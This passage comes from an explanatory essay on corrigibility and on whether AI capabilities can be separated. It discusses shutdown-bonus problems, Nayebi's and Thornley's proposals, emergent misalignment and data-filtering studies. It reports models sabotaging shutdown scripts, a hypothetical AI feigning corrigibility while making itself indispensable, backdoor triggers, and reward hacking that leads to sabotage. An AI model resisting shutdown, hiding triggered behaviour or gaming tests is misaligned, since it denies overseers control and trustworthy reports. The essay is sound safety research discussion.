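A system with the exception 222 + 222 = 555 still has all the knowledge it needs to work out the right answer. Presburger arithmetic doesn't have this problem, because nothing in it conflicts with the lack of multiplication.

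### Three pressures on a false sum

In online discussion of the example, readers have described three ways in which a capable system might undo the exception.

The system might learn from experience that 222 + 222 is not 555. Suppose it puts 222 apples in a crate with 222 others and counts 444. Any system that learns from its mistakes has some process that traces a surprise back to the belief that caused it and changes that belief. The designers would have to protect the false sum from this process, and then protect that safeguard, since the process could change it too.

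The system might also find the conflict by reasoning, without counting any apples. It knows that 111 + 111 = 222 and that four 111s make 444, so 222 + 222 should be 444, not 555. A system that looks for general principles will check whether its beliefs are consistent. Once it investigates, the false sum is by far the easiest belief to give up.

Or the system might apply the exception only to what it says. It might learn that people want to hear "555" in answer to one odd question, treat the question as a test of memory, and still plan with 444. Blocking one route to a conclusion also leaves any other routes open. The system could get 444 without adding 222 to 222 by multiplying both numbers by four, adding 888 and 888 to get 1,776, and dividing by four.

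This last possibility is the most worrying for corrigibility, because the system would pass the obvious tests. An AI could agree to every shutdown its operators tried in training, and sincerely describe itself as willing to be shut down, while its long-range plans made it less and less likely that anybody would press the shutdown button. For example, it might make itself so indispensable that nobody would be willing to shut it down. It could do this without breaking the rule it had learned, which covers only what to do once somebody presses the button.

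None of this rules out a stable exception, as Yudkowsky conceded in 2021 when he imagined a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5. Such a mind would be very odd. It would have to avoid relying on the false sum whenever the answer mattered, either not notice that it was doing so or have a false explanation for it, and keep believing the sum when other minds pointed out the mistake. But if such a mind could exist, premise 4 must be a claim about current methods, and experiments can provide evidence about it.

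### Beliefs and goals

The comparison treats corrigibility like a false belief, but corrigibility mostly concerns a system's goals. Item 21 of *AGI Ruin* itself explains why the difference matters. When a system has a wrong belief, Yudkowsky writes, "reality hits back" at its predictions, and training corrects the error. Goals get no such correction, because many different sets of goals are stable and consistent. He uses this to argue that a system's abilities will generalise further than its good behaviour.

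But experience does not push a good goal towards a bad one either. A system with the goal of obeying a shutdown order makes no wrong predictions because of it. It can count apples, prove theorems and predict exactly what will happen after it is switched off. The arithmetic example is persuasive because experience pushes against a false sum, and that pressure does not directly apply to goals.

Yudkowsky's answer is instrumental convergence, which he sums up in item 23 as "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". A robot that stays on so that it can deliver coffee is reasoning correctly from a true belief, that it needs power, and a goal its designers gave it. To make it accept shutdown, they would have to stop it from drawing a conclusion that follows from beliefs and goals they want it to have. In item 24, Yudkowsky stresses that the core of general reasoning was not previously neutral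 about corrigibility.

This does rescue the analogy, but only for a system with another goal that shutdown would frustrate. Corrigibility conflicts with that goal, such as getting the coffee, and not directly with the facts. Training can add to the conflict. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, argued in an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin that nearly every training run also rewards models for persisting, acquiring resources and not being shut down. If he is right, goals do get something like the correction that item 21 reserves for beliefs, but it pushes them away from corrigibility.

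Researchers disagree about how strongly present systems tend to resist shutdown. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, reported in 2025 that some language models sabotaged a script that was about to shut them down partway through a set of maths problems. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind read the models' written reasoning and suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. When they told the models that allowing shutdown mattered more than finishing the task, the resistance disappeared. Palisade's researchers replied that in their own tests some resistance persisted despite very explicit instructions, and increased when they moved those instructions to the part of the prompt reserved for developers, which models are supposed to treat as more authoritative. The experiments show that a model can resist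 shutdown to finish a trivial task, but not that a deep drive is responsible, since a change of wording shouldn't be enough to remove one.

### Why a simple bonus for shutting down doesn't work

Premise 3 rests partly on MIRI's failure to find a formula for an agent that accepts shutdown without seeking it. Suppose, for example, that a robot expects a score of 10 from delivering coffee, and its designers give it a score of X for shutting down when someone presses a button. If X is less than 10, the robot has a reason to keep people away from the button. If X is more than 10, it has a reason to press the button itself. Setting X at 10 works until the robot spills half the coffee and expects only 6, when it would prefer to be shut down.

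An improved version recalculates X when the button is pressed, so that the robot always gets the score it would otherwise have expected. It then gains nothing by interfering with the button, but it also gains nothing by keeping the button working, telling its operators the truth about it, or making sure that any other robots it builds have one.

Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues set out the full requirements in *Corrigibility* (2015). The agent should shut down when asked, should not prevent people from pressing the shutdown button or cause it to be pressed, should ensure that any agents it creates also obey shutdown, and should otherwise pursue its normal goal. They looked for such an agent among those that maximise expected utility, meaning agents that score every possible outcome on a single scale and choose the action with the best average score. Critics of MIRI's argument point out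 that neither humans nor language models behave like this, so a failure to find a corrigible agent of this type is weaker evidence about other types. Several researchers have since tried to get around the problem by changing the agent's goal or how it chooses actions.

### Making corrigibility the only goal

Harms's proposal, "corrigibility as a singular target", would give an AI no aim except to be correctable by its operators. In the interview with Wiblin, he argues that earlier work treated corrigibility as a constraint on some other goal, such as curing cancer, and that the other goal gives an AI reasons to resist. Under his proposal, the AI would obey its operators in careful, low-impact ways, tell them about things that might be going wrong, and generally keep them in charge.

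Such an AI could still fetch coffee, but only because its operators had asked for some. If they then told it to stop, it would no longer have a reason to fetch the coffee, and so no reason to resist the order. The usual argument about means and ends now favours corrigibility, because an AI that wants above all to be correctable has a reason to keep its off-switch working and to warn people about flaws in its own design. Deference would no longer be an exception like 222 + 222 = 555, because the AI would take it into account in every decision.

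Harms's reply therefore bears on premise 3 but hardly affects premise 4, because somebody still has to get this goal into a neural network. Harms describes how a system that learns to seek a thumbs-up from its users might keep valuing the thumbs-up after it stopped being a sign of anything good. Similarly, an AI rewarded for deferring might come to value the appearance of deferring. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025), a research agenda that Harms co-wrote, suggests several training methods. One is to reward agents according to a formal measure of corrigibility while they interact with simulated operators, and then train a language model on the successful episodes. In another, testers attack the model with situations chosen to make it disobey. These are plans, and Harms told Wiblin that essentially no one had tested the idea in practice.

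Harms calls the plan "extremely dangerous" and would rather companies slowed down. An AI with no values of its own would also serve whoever controlled it, whatever they wanted. In the *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Harms defends the proposal against Jeremy Gillen, a fellow alignment researcher who shares his fear of superintelligent AI. Gillen doubts that attempting it would make a superintelligence behave better on an early enough try. Harms later wrote that conversations with Gillen and others had convinced him that parts of the proposal were flawed and needed serious revision.

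### Nayebi's ranked objectives

Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, keeps the ordinary task but ranks it last. He proves that an agent which maximises the discounted total of a single reward can't be guaranteed to meet all five 2015 requirements. His proof covers environments in which the agent can switch itself off, tamper with its own reward, and reach catastrophes that the reward mistakenly scores as good. He then gives the agent five separate scores, for deferring to a human, leaving the off-switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding side effects that close off future options, and doing its task. He weights each score so much more heavily than the ones after it that no gain on the task can make up for a loss of safety.

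Nayebi proves the basic result for a game with one round. The agent can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a human to approve it or switch the agent off. Suppose the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and the task score runs from −1 to 1. These weights meet Nayebi's conditions if any side effect that counts incurs at least half the maximum penalty. Deferring scores +1 and acting without permission scores −1, so with a weight of 10 the difference is 20. By acting alone, the agent could gain at most 12 on truthfulness, 5 on side effects and 2 on the task. It can gain nothing on the off-switch, because waiting already leaves the switch as it was. The most it could gain is therefore 19, which is less than the 20 it would lose, so it always waits.

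The proof that the agent defers is not very surprising, since the largest part of its score is for deferring. It is more interesting that the agent meets the other requirements at the same time, and that the result holds regardless of how much the human and the agent each know. The result does not guarantee that the agent will do any good. Nayebi shows that an agent can be corrigible but harmful on average, or beneficial but not corrigible. He can guarantee a benefit only by assuming that the human switches the agent off whenever its proposal looks worse than doing nothing.

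Real systems would have to learn the five scores, and would do so imperfectly. Nayebi proves that the chance of a failure grows at most in proportion to the error. With the weights above, a combined error of 0.01 means the chance that the agent lies, acts without permission or causes a side effect that counts is at most 3.2 per cent. An error of 0.3 raises that bound to 96 per cent. The theorem also requires the error to be small for every possible history of the game, including histories unlike anything in training, where the errors will be large according to premise 4. So the theorem shows what would follow if the learned scores generalised well, but gives no reason to expect that they will.

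Nayebi extends the result to many rounds, in which the agent can also create other agents, but the conditions become very demanding. The agent counts a score in each round at a fraction γ of the same score one round earlier. The theorem requires each of three safety margins to be greater than 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the largest total score available in one round. This is the most that all later rounds together could change the agent's total. One of the margins is always smaller than the fourth weight, which is for side effects, and his other conditions make M more than four and a half times that weight. The theorem's requirement can therefore be met only if γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1/9, so γ must be below 0.1. The agent must then count a score two rounds from now at less than 1 per cent of the same score now.

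So the multi-round guarantee covers only agents with almost no concern for the future. It is limited in this way because an agent that earns points for deferring in every round would lose all its later points if it were switched off, which would give it a reason to stay on. This is the coffee problem again, with deference in place of coffee. The theorem avoids the problem by making later rounds count for very little, but Yudkowsky worries about systems that are dangerous because they plan far ahead. Nayebi says his results are not a ready-made solution for current language models.

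He also considers a hacked agent. No general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever violate corrigibility, for the same reason that none can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop. Checking the agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps is feasible, but it can't rule out a later violation.

### Changing how the agent compares outcomes

A different approach leaves the goal as it is and removes the agent's reason to care whether people interfere. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a procedure that turns nearly any goal into a corrigible version of itself. For each possible action, the agent predicts how much reward it would get if it could prevent any change to its goals without giving up any reward, then picks the action with the highest prediction. Since the agent already assumes this protection in every prediction, resisting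 a change would not raise any of them.

This works only if the agent pursues the predictions myopically, choosing each action for that action's predicted reward and not to influence later predictions. This short-sightedness is narrower than Nayebi's, because the predictions can concern the distant future. Hudson proves that these goals perform as well as any corrigible goals can and give the agent no incentive to deliberately modify itself. They led to corrigible behaviour in small simulated worlds and in language models given the idea in a prompt. The question, as in premise 4, is whether training would produce an agent that is myopic in exactly this respect and stays so as it becomes more capable.

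In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley drops the assumption that an agent can compare every pair of outcomes. He proposes training agents to have preferences only between futures in which they are shut down at the same time. If it would be shut down at noon either way, such an agent would prefer making ten coffees to making five. But it would have no preference between making ten coffees before a shutdown at noon and making twenty before a shutdown at six.

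An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. If it were indifferent, adding one extra coffee to either option would make it choose that one. An agent that simply lacks a preference still lacks one after the coffee is added, just as a person who can't choose between two careers may remain undecided when one of them offers another ten pounds a year. Thornley argues that, with some further conditions on how it handles risk, such an agent would not spend resources to hasten or delay its shutdown. It could still work hard at its task until it was shut down.

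An agent with incomplete preferences needs an extra rule for choosing when it lacks a preference, and only some rules keep it safe to shut down. A pessimist can also object that a capable agent would benefit from filling in the gaps, much as the bank would benefit from repairing its addition. Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents in small simulated worlds, with rewards that shrink if an agent keeps choosing the same lifespan. The agents learned to vary how long they stayed on while collecting rewards efficiently within each lifespan. This shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce the pattern in a simple agent. But these agents couldn't reflect on their preferences and revise them, so the experiments can't show whether the pattern would survive in an agent that could.

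### False facts in language models

Researchers can test the arithmetic half of the analogy fairly directly by putting a false belief into a language model and observing how the model changes. Early attempts altered a few numbers inside a model to insert one new fact. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, checked whether facts that follow from the new one changed too. If an edit gives a man a new son, for instance, the model's answers should also give the man's daughter a new brother. The editing methods they tested often failed to make these further changes.

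These edited models resembled the function with one changed sum. They kept the exception but didn't use it in their reasoning. This is some evidence against the idea that any competent system will notice and repair an inconsistency. Yudkowsky could reply that these models were weak and had little of the coherent core that would make the repair, and the experiments can't rule that out.

Later methods were much more effective. Researchers had a language model write many documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that took a false fact for granted, and then trained another model on them. The false facts have ranged from bad advice about baking cakes to an incorrect law of gravity. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply such facts took hold by checking whether a model used the fact in estimates several logical steps away, whether it kept to the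 fact when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembled that for true statements. On these tests, facts taught through these documents often behaved like real knowledge, while facts taught through simple prompts or direct edits did not.

The method worked badly for facts that contradicted basic knowledge about the world. Those beliefs were brittle, and the model represented them differently from things it had learned in the ordinary way. This is close to what Yudkowsky's analogy predicts. A false belief about the right oven temperature for a cake can last because little else depends on it, but 222 + 222 = 555 conflicts with the rest of arithmetic. The evidence therefore supports the analogy for beliefs, but it doesn't settle whether corrigibility is more like the false sum or the oven temperature. If experience doesn't correct goals, corrigibility may be closer to the oven temperature.

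### When narrow training spreads

Premise 4 is that a trained exception will fail to reach new situations. Experiments since 2025 have shown that an exception can also spread much further than intended. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure computer code without telling the user. On a selection of open-ended questions unrelated to code, the newly trained model gave harmful answers about 20 per cent of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no harmful answers to these questions.

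The researchers also trained a model on the same insecure code, but had the users request it for a computer security class. That model did not become generally harmful. The code was identical, so the earlier model must have generalized from something about the kind of assistant that would write such code without being asked. In another version, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the user's message contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave harmful answers when the phrase was present and almost none when it was absent. So training can produce a sharply limited exception if the examples mark the limit clearly, and people who test the model without knowing the phrase won't find the exception.

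Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, studied why the behaviour spreads. They trained models on bad medical advice and found that the models became harmful in general. To get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to add a penalty for changing its behaviour on other subjects. The general solution fitted the training examples more efficiently and was more stable when perturbed. In the arithmetic example, this resembles moving towards the clock with 111 hours, a simple system that produces the false sum but is wrong everywhere, rather than the patched function that is wrong only once.

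This spread is a problem for anyone who wants a narrow exception, but it could help with corrigibility, because a disposition to accept correction might also spread from a limited set of examples to the rest of a model's behaviour. The experiments make this plausible but don't establish it, because the harmful models drew on a type of character that is common in human writing, while very powerful agents that gladly let others switch them off are much rarer there.

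There is also evidence of safety training that did not spread far enough. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., 2025) describes an Anthropic model that learned to cheat on programming tasks by passing the automatic tests without solving the problem. It then behaved badly in other ways, including attempts at sabotage. Standard conversational safety training made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked on tasks as an agent. Premise 4 predicts this pattern, although the step from chatting to programming is much smaller than the one Yudkowsky has in mind.

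More varied safety training helped. So did telling the model, in its instructions during the original training, that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to sabotage elsewhere. As with the security class, whether the behaviour spread depended on what the context implied about the reasons for it. The false sum is different, because 222 + 222 = 555 conflicts with the rest of arithmetic regardless of why a system says it.

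## Whether one capability can be had without another

A system that outputs 222 + 222 = 555 still has everything it needs to find the right answer, so this exception to its arithmetic may not last. Designers could avoid that problem by building a system that never acquires the unwanted ability. A chess program, for example, has no hidden knowledge of letter-writing that could emerge later. But this approach works only if the system can have the wanted ability without the unwanted one.

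Two capabilities are separable if a system can have one at a high level without the other. This can hold in one direction only. Many children can add but not multiply, whereas anyone who multiplies long numbers on paper also has to add. Separability can also depend on how a system is built, since an engineer who designs every circuit can leave out capabilities that would develop on their own during training.

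Lacking a capability is also a matter of degree. Two systems may both fail a test of an ability today, though one would need months of training to acquire it and the other only a single hint. A limit by domain is therefore real to the extent that the system lacks something the unwanted task needs and could not easily acquire it. If the system has everything the task needs and merely declines to do it, the limit is a disposition, and somebody has to make sure it lasts.

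### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* uses driving red cars and driving blue cars as an example of inseparable abilities. It states that nobody can build a system that can drive only red cars, because every method of driving them also works for blue ones. Steering, braking and judging distances don't depend on the paint. If training rewards a system for driving red cars well, the system will find methods that work for any colour, even if it never drives a blue car. Designers could add a check that stops the car whenever the paint is blue, but the system would still have the skill, and anyone who disabled the check could use it. Yudkowsky made this distinction himself in 2021, when he allowed that one might ask for a system that can drive blue cars but refuses to.

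The claim is hard to dispute for cars, but it is much less clear which other pairs of tasks are as closely related. Driving a lorry uses most of the same skill, flying a plane uses some of it, and playing chess uses almost none. The argument matters for AI safety only if the tasks people want from an advanced system are about as close to the ones they fear as driving a red car is to driving a blue one.

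Yudkowsky thinks different capabilities are more closely connected than people suppose. The human brain has areas for vision and for coordinating movement but none for designing cars, so people design cars with abilities that evolved for other purposes. He had argued about this years earlier with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to need separate training in many specific domains. Yudkowsky counted GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as evidence against Hanson's view, because a fairly simple design had learned many different tasks from text.

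An agent that maximises expected utility has no separate part that supplies ambition, and it chooses modest plans and alarming ones in the same way. Leaving out "drive" or "emotion", as many people have suggested, therefore wouldn't make it less ambitious. In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky argues that to know which limits are easy, designers need a good picture of the system's subprocesses, because the everyday names of tasks don't show where its capabilities naturally divide. That picture is hard to get for neural networks, because nobody can simply read off their subprocesses.

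### A machine that only proves theorems

In the September 2021 chat, Ngo tested Yudkowsky's view with the example of a system trained to prove mathematical theorems, perhaps by having one AI set problems for another to solve. He expected that the system could become far better than any human at proving theorems without having goals about the real world.

Ngo argued that it should be significantly easier to build an AI that matches Einstein at science than one that is equally good at taking over the world. GPT-3 could already do a range of reasoning tasks, although it hardly behaved as if it were pursuing goals. Humans do pursue goals, but their ancestors spent their days trying to survive rather than solving maths problems. Ngo thought that people want to take over the world mainly because it resembles things they evolved to do, such as taking over a tribe, and that an AI with a different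 history might have no such drive. Evolution also did very little to optimise human brains for science.

Yudkowsky replied that Ngo's estimate was predictably biased, because someone who doesn't know what it takes to prove theorems will underestimate how much this ability has in common with others. Human mathematicians reuse the reasoning their ancestors applied to stone handaxes and to each other, so a system that learned to prove theorems might turn out to be good with tools and people as well. Ngo answered that ignorance can also bias us the other way, because we tend to lump abilities together when we don't know the mechanisms behind them. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that someone who knew nothing about eyes, ears, or the brain areas that serve them would be too quick to assume that any mind able to see could also hear.

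Alex Turner, an AI researcher who commented on the transcript, raised another doubt about the handaxe example. Evolution could hardly have selected people for proving theorems, so humans must prove them with abilities that evolved for something else. Human mathematicians show that one kind of theorem prover also reasons about people, but this is only modest evidence that provers that came about differently would too.

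Yudkowsky then made a considerable concession. He imagined that the world could be saved by a machine-readable proof of one theorem only slightly beyond human reach, such as the ABC conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of two numbers and of their sum. He said that a plausible way to get the proof would be to build a "shallow" mind that memorised a huge number of patterns in proofs by practising against itself. It would never grasp mathematics as abstractly as people do, but its broad memory and deep search might suffice. He wasn't sure that this would work, only that his model of intelligence didn't rule it out.

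Ngo had been thinking of something stronger, an AI that understands mathematics more deeply than humans do and perhaps nothing else. Yudkowsky was less dismissive of even this idea than his slogans suggest. He thought that proving theorems involves goals, since mathematicians prove smaller results on the way to larger ones, and that a machine would need something like AlphaZero's search procedure to guide its work. But he thought that procedure might be powerful enough without being able to reflect on itself.

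He also thought the level of ability mattered more than usual in this case. He normally regards the difference between a "village idiot" and Einstein as tiny on the scale of possible minds. But if a general AI had reached village-idiot level by training only on subjects like mathematics, he thought people could probably use some of its outputs without destroying the world. He was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

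### From theorems to science

Ngo hoped that a system like the theorem prover could do other scientific work, including research on alignment. The two disagreed much more about this. A computer can check a formal proof, but people have to understand and judge a scientific result. Science also requires hypotheses about the real world, so the AI has to model that world. It often requires experiments too, so the AI has to plan actions for their effects. Yudkowsky placed a system that only analyses data it didn't help collect somewhere between mathematics and active science. He could not think of a pivotal act for which such a system would be enough.

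Ngo saw these differences as matters of degree. Some physics is barely distinguishable from mathematics, and reading particle collider data is very unlike controlling a body in the physical world. Depending on its training, a system might have a little or a lot of ability to plan for effects. He imagined an AI that reasons well over a few hours or days but not over more than a week, because nobody trained it to reason for longer. Yudkowsky mentioned a language model that, as he remembered it, had trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then handled about 4,000. Neither was surprised by that, but it shows that the longest task in training need not be the longest a system can manage.

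Turner's best-known comment is a reply to Yudkowsky's remark that every output of an AI affects the world, whatever its programmers call the task. Turner pointed out that a program that plays Pac-Man also affects the world, yet the best possible way of playing Pac-Man is harmless. The important change, on this argument, is in subject matter, when people become part of the system's plans. This is a good reply to the idea that skill alone is dangerous, but it assumes that the program considers only moves in the game. A program that also modelled its computer and the person who might unplug it would have other ways to protect its score.

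Both men accepted that a mind could be superb at proofs without wanting to control the world. They disagreed on three empirical questions: whether training for high skill at proofs tends to find methods that also work on people and machines, how much skill it takes before this happens, and whether useful research is more like a proof or an experiment.

Events since then have given each of them some support. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which combines a language model with a search method based on AlphaZero's, solved three of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. It writes proofs that a computer can check, and is close to the prover Yudkowsky had sketched. In 2025, general-purpose language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems, writing their proofs in ordinary prose. A specialised prover is clearly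 possible, but developers soon got further with systems that can do much besides mathematics.

### Abilities that come in families

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), argued more generally that some abilities come only together with others. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They called this feature of thought systematicity, and explained it by supposing that thoughts have parts. A mind that has the parts and can combine them in one order can also combine them in the other. A tourist who has memorised a sentence from a phrase book may be unable to produce a closely related one, because he never learned the parts.

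Fodor and Pylyshyn used this argument to criticize neural networks. They said that a network can be trained to handle both sentences, but that nothing about networks as such guarantees it, so networks can't explain why human minds always manage both. If they are right, a network could have one capability without the other, which would help anyone who wants a limited AI.

A language model can be good at one task and much worse at another that most people would expect to go with it. Berglund and colleagues reported in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33 per cent of the time. Models could reverse the relation when the fact was in their prompt, but had trouble when they had seen it only in training.

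Systematicity lets a system recombine what it already has, but it doesn't supply facts that the system has never met and can't infer. So designers will probably have more success withholding facts than withholding a way of reasoning about the facts they leave in. For example, a system that can find flaws in a program in order to fix them can also find the flaws an attacker would want.

### Drexler's services

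In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that the debate has gone wrong by picturing intelligence as the property of a single mind. He begins by distinguishing learning from competence. People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly and an expert intelligent because of what he can already do. The two are hard to separate in humans, though it is possible. If a drug stopped an expert from forming long-term memories, he could still give brilliant answers.

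AI developers routinely separate the ability to do a task from the ability to learn. They train a system and then release a fixed version, which can work without learning anything more. AlphaZero shows how capable such fixed systems can be. DeepMind used one general learning method to produce champion-level players of chess, shogi and Go, but it trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network can't play Go.

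Drexler extends this to AI as a whole. He defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and observes that a system can do this by building another system, without changing itself. A society could therefore have AI services for almost every task, including developing new services, without any one agent that does everything. Systems for translation, theorem proving, aircraft design and computer security "will or readily could be" largely distinct, and each would call on narrower systems. Some systems would propose plans and others would criticise them.

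On Drexler's view, an AI can know a great deal and still be limited. A translation service may translate better if it knows a lot about the world, but it remains limited as long as it only translates. Drexler says people already develop AI this way and recommends that they continue. He warns that such services could still empower bad actors or help somebody build a dangerous agent.

Drexler's description has held up less well than his advice. In 2019 he could point to separate systems for translating languages, steering cars, recognising faces and playing Go. Many people now use one general model for translation, mathematics and programming. This affects what "bounded service" means. A specialised aircraft designer is limited in what it can do, whereas a general model assigned to aircraft design is limited by how people use it, so the red-car argument applies to it in full. Freezing a model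 also constrains its behaviour less than Drexler's distinction suggests, because the model can still use what it reads during a task.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Some writers would rather limit an AI's broad properties than the subjects it knows about. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, treats full AGI as the combination of high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth and adaptability) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He argues that this combination makes humans so effective and would let AI replace them. He proposes that developers instead build "Tool AI", which may be extremely capable as long as it isn't high in all three properties and people can control it to a degree that matches its power.

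The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, adopts this account and gives three examples of systems outside the overlap. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in one domain but has neither autonomy nor generality. A robotic lawn mower is autonomous but has little intelligence or generality. A future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would be autonomous and intelligent, but Bengio and colleagues consider the risk of it escaping control negligible because it could only drive.

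They also give a method for limiting each property. Developers can limit autonomy by restricting what a system can access, generality by suppressing its abilities in risky domains, and intelligence by using a system no stronger than the job requires. They concede that these methods "are not always reliable or competitive in practical applications".

The examples show that a system can be high on one or two of the properties and low on the rest. They leave open whether a very general and very intelligent system would stay low on autonomy, the combination Ngo hoped for and Yudkowsky doubted. Recent history is not encouraging, because general models lacked autonomy for a while but developers wanted it and worked to add it. In early 2025, Aguirre described autonomy as lagging behind the other two properties, while noting that major companies were putting vast resources into it. By mid-2026, Bengio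 and colleagues reported a sharp rise in the use of AI agents and in how autonomously they work.

The account is also mainly about losing control of an AI. A narrow system with no autonomy can still be dangerous when used by someone who means harm. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that specialised biological models might help people design new pathogens. Such a model could be as far from the overlap as AlphaFold is.

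### Specialists, and scores that rise together

A system can have superhuman skill in one domain and none in most others, as chess engines and AlphaFold do. This is partly because, for their tasks, people can state exactly what a good result is, every input has the same form, and training examples are plentiful or easy to generate. A chess position also contains no information about people, money or computers, so a system trained only on chess positions cannot learn about those subjects. Alignment research, vaccine development and running a company differ in these respects.

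Skills tend to rise together in general models. *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) compared 29 language models on 27 tasks and found that three broad factors, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling, accounted for much of the variation in scores. The scores were far from independent, but a single overall ability did not explain them. Aguirre also expects abilities to correlate imperfectly, and perhaps differently in AI than in humans.

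The same pattern holds for abilities that people would like to keep apart. In 2026, the general models that lead in mathematics also lead in cyber tasks. Bengio and colleagues report that new models have raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000 per cent.

Test scores alone can't show that mathematical skill brings hacking skill with it. Children with bigger feet have larger vocabularies because they tend to be older. Similarly, a larger model trained on more data of every kind will score higher in mathematics, programming and history, even if none of these skills depends on the others. To find out which abilities depend on each other, researchers need models that are alike in size and training except that one was not trained on a particular domain. Several groups have now built such models.

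### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. For some of the models, they first removed text related to dual-use biology, which has both benign and harmful uses. Their stricter filter removed documents that contained terms from a list, about 8 to 10 per cent of the total.

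The filtered models learned much less of the removed material. They did no better than chance on a test that scored each possible answer separately instead of showing them all the options. The researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities such as common sense, reading comprehension and knowledge of other subjects.

Measuring whether a model lacked knowledge of the subject took some care. The original test had four options per question, so random guessing would score 25 per cent, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent. The unfiltered model had trained only until it reached 50 per cent. A model might therefore seem to know the subject when it had only learned patterns in how people write exam questions. The researchers also used a version of the test that left out the questions three other models could answer from the options alone.

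Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to separate more closely related domains. They removed medicine and tried to keep biology, in models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. They filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents, partly because documents about one subject can contain material from another. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents.

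The largest filtered model scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology, other sciences or the humanities. It predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth as much computation. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth as much computation, and it harmed biology more for the same reduction in medicine.

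Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. This is surprising because a model that knows no medicine might be expected to be bad at recognising the medical questions it should refuse, and earlier work on toxic language had found a similar problem.

Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar experiment on protein models, which learn by filling in hidden parts of protein sequences. Their models ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and they removed the proteins of all viruses from the data. Skill with other proteins hardly changed. The cleanest comparison concerns predicting the effects of mutations. As the models grew from the smallest size to the largest, the filtered ones made 99 per cent of the improvement that the unfiltered ones made on non-viral proteins, but only about 36 per cent of the improvement on viral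 ones. (The second figure is uncertain, and could be anywhere from 13 to 60 per cent.)

The loss was very uneven, however. Most of it came from a single family of viruses, and some other families showed almost none. In the larger models, filtering also harmed predictions of a viral protein's stability less than predictions of how well it would function. This is likely because the same chemistry holds viral and non-viral proteins together, so the model could learn much of it from the proteins that remained. "Viral proteins" is a sensible category for biologists, but the network's abilities only partly divided along that line. *Limited AGI* warns about this, although here the researchers found the dividing lines by experiment, without first understanding the model's internals.

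### What happens as models grow

Rathi and Radford found that the difference between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size, as did Maiwald and colleagues. Someone who expects capable systems to fill gaps by inference might have predicted that filtering would matter less in larger models.

This is encouraging, but the filtered models improved too, and the gap widened because the unfiltered ones improved faster. For mutations of viral proteins, the correlation between predictions and laboratory results rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. If a model becomes dangerous at some fixed level of skill, a large filtered model might reach that level even though a small one did not. Filtering would then have delayed the danger, possibly for a long time.

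The models in all three studies are also small. Rathi and Radford chose medicine as a stand-in because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. None of the models in the three studies could work out missing facts from the ones they had, which is what Yudkowsky fears a strong general reasoner would do. The experiments are good evidence that developers can separate bodies of knowledge in present-day networks, but weaker evidence about a system that can do its own research.

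These results also fit the expectation that facts are easier to withhold than ways of reasoning. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage that contained the answer to a question, the models used it about as well as unfiltered ones did, so they had learned to read biology without learning the withheld facts. O'Brien and colleagues see some advantage in this for companies that keep their models on their own servers. Such a company could give a model access to a restricted database only when it works for trusted users.

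### Removing an ability after training

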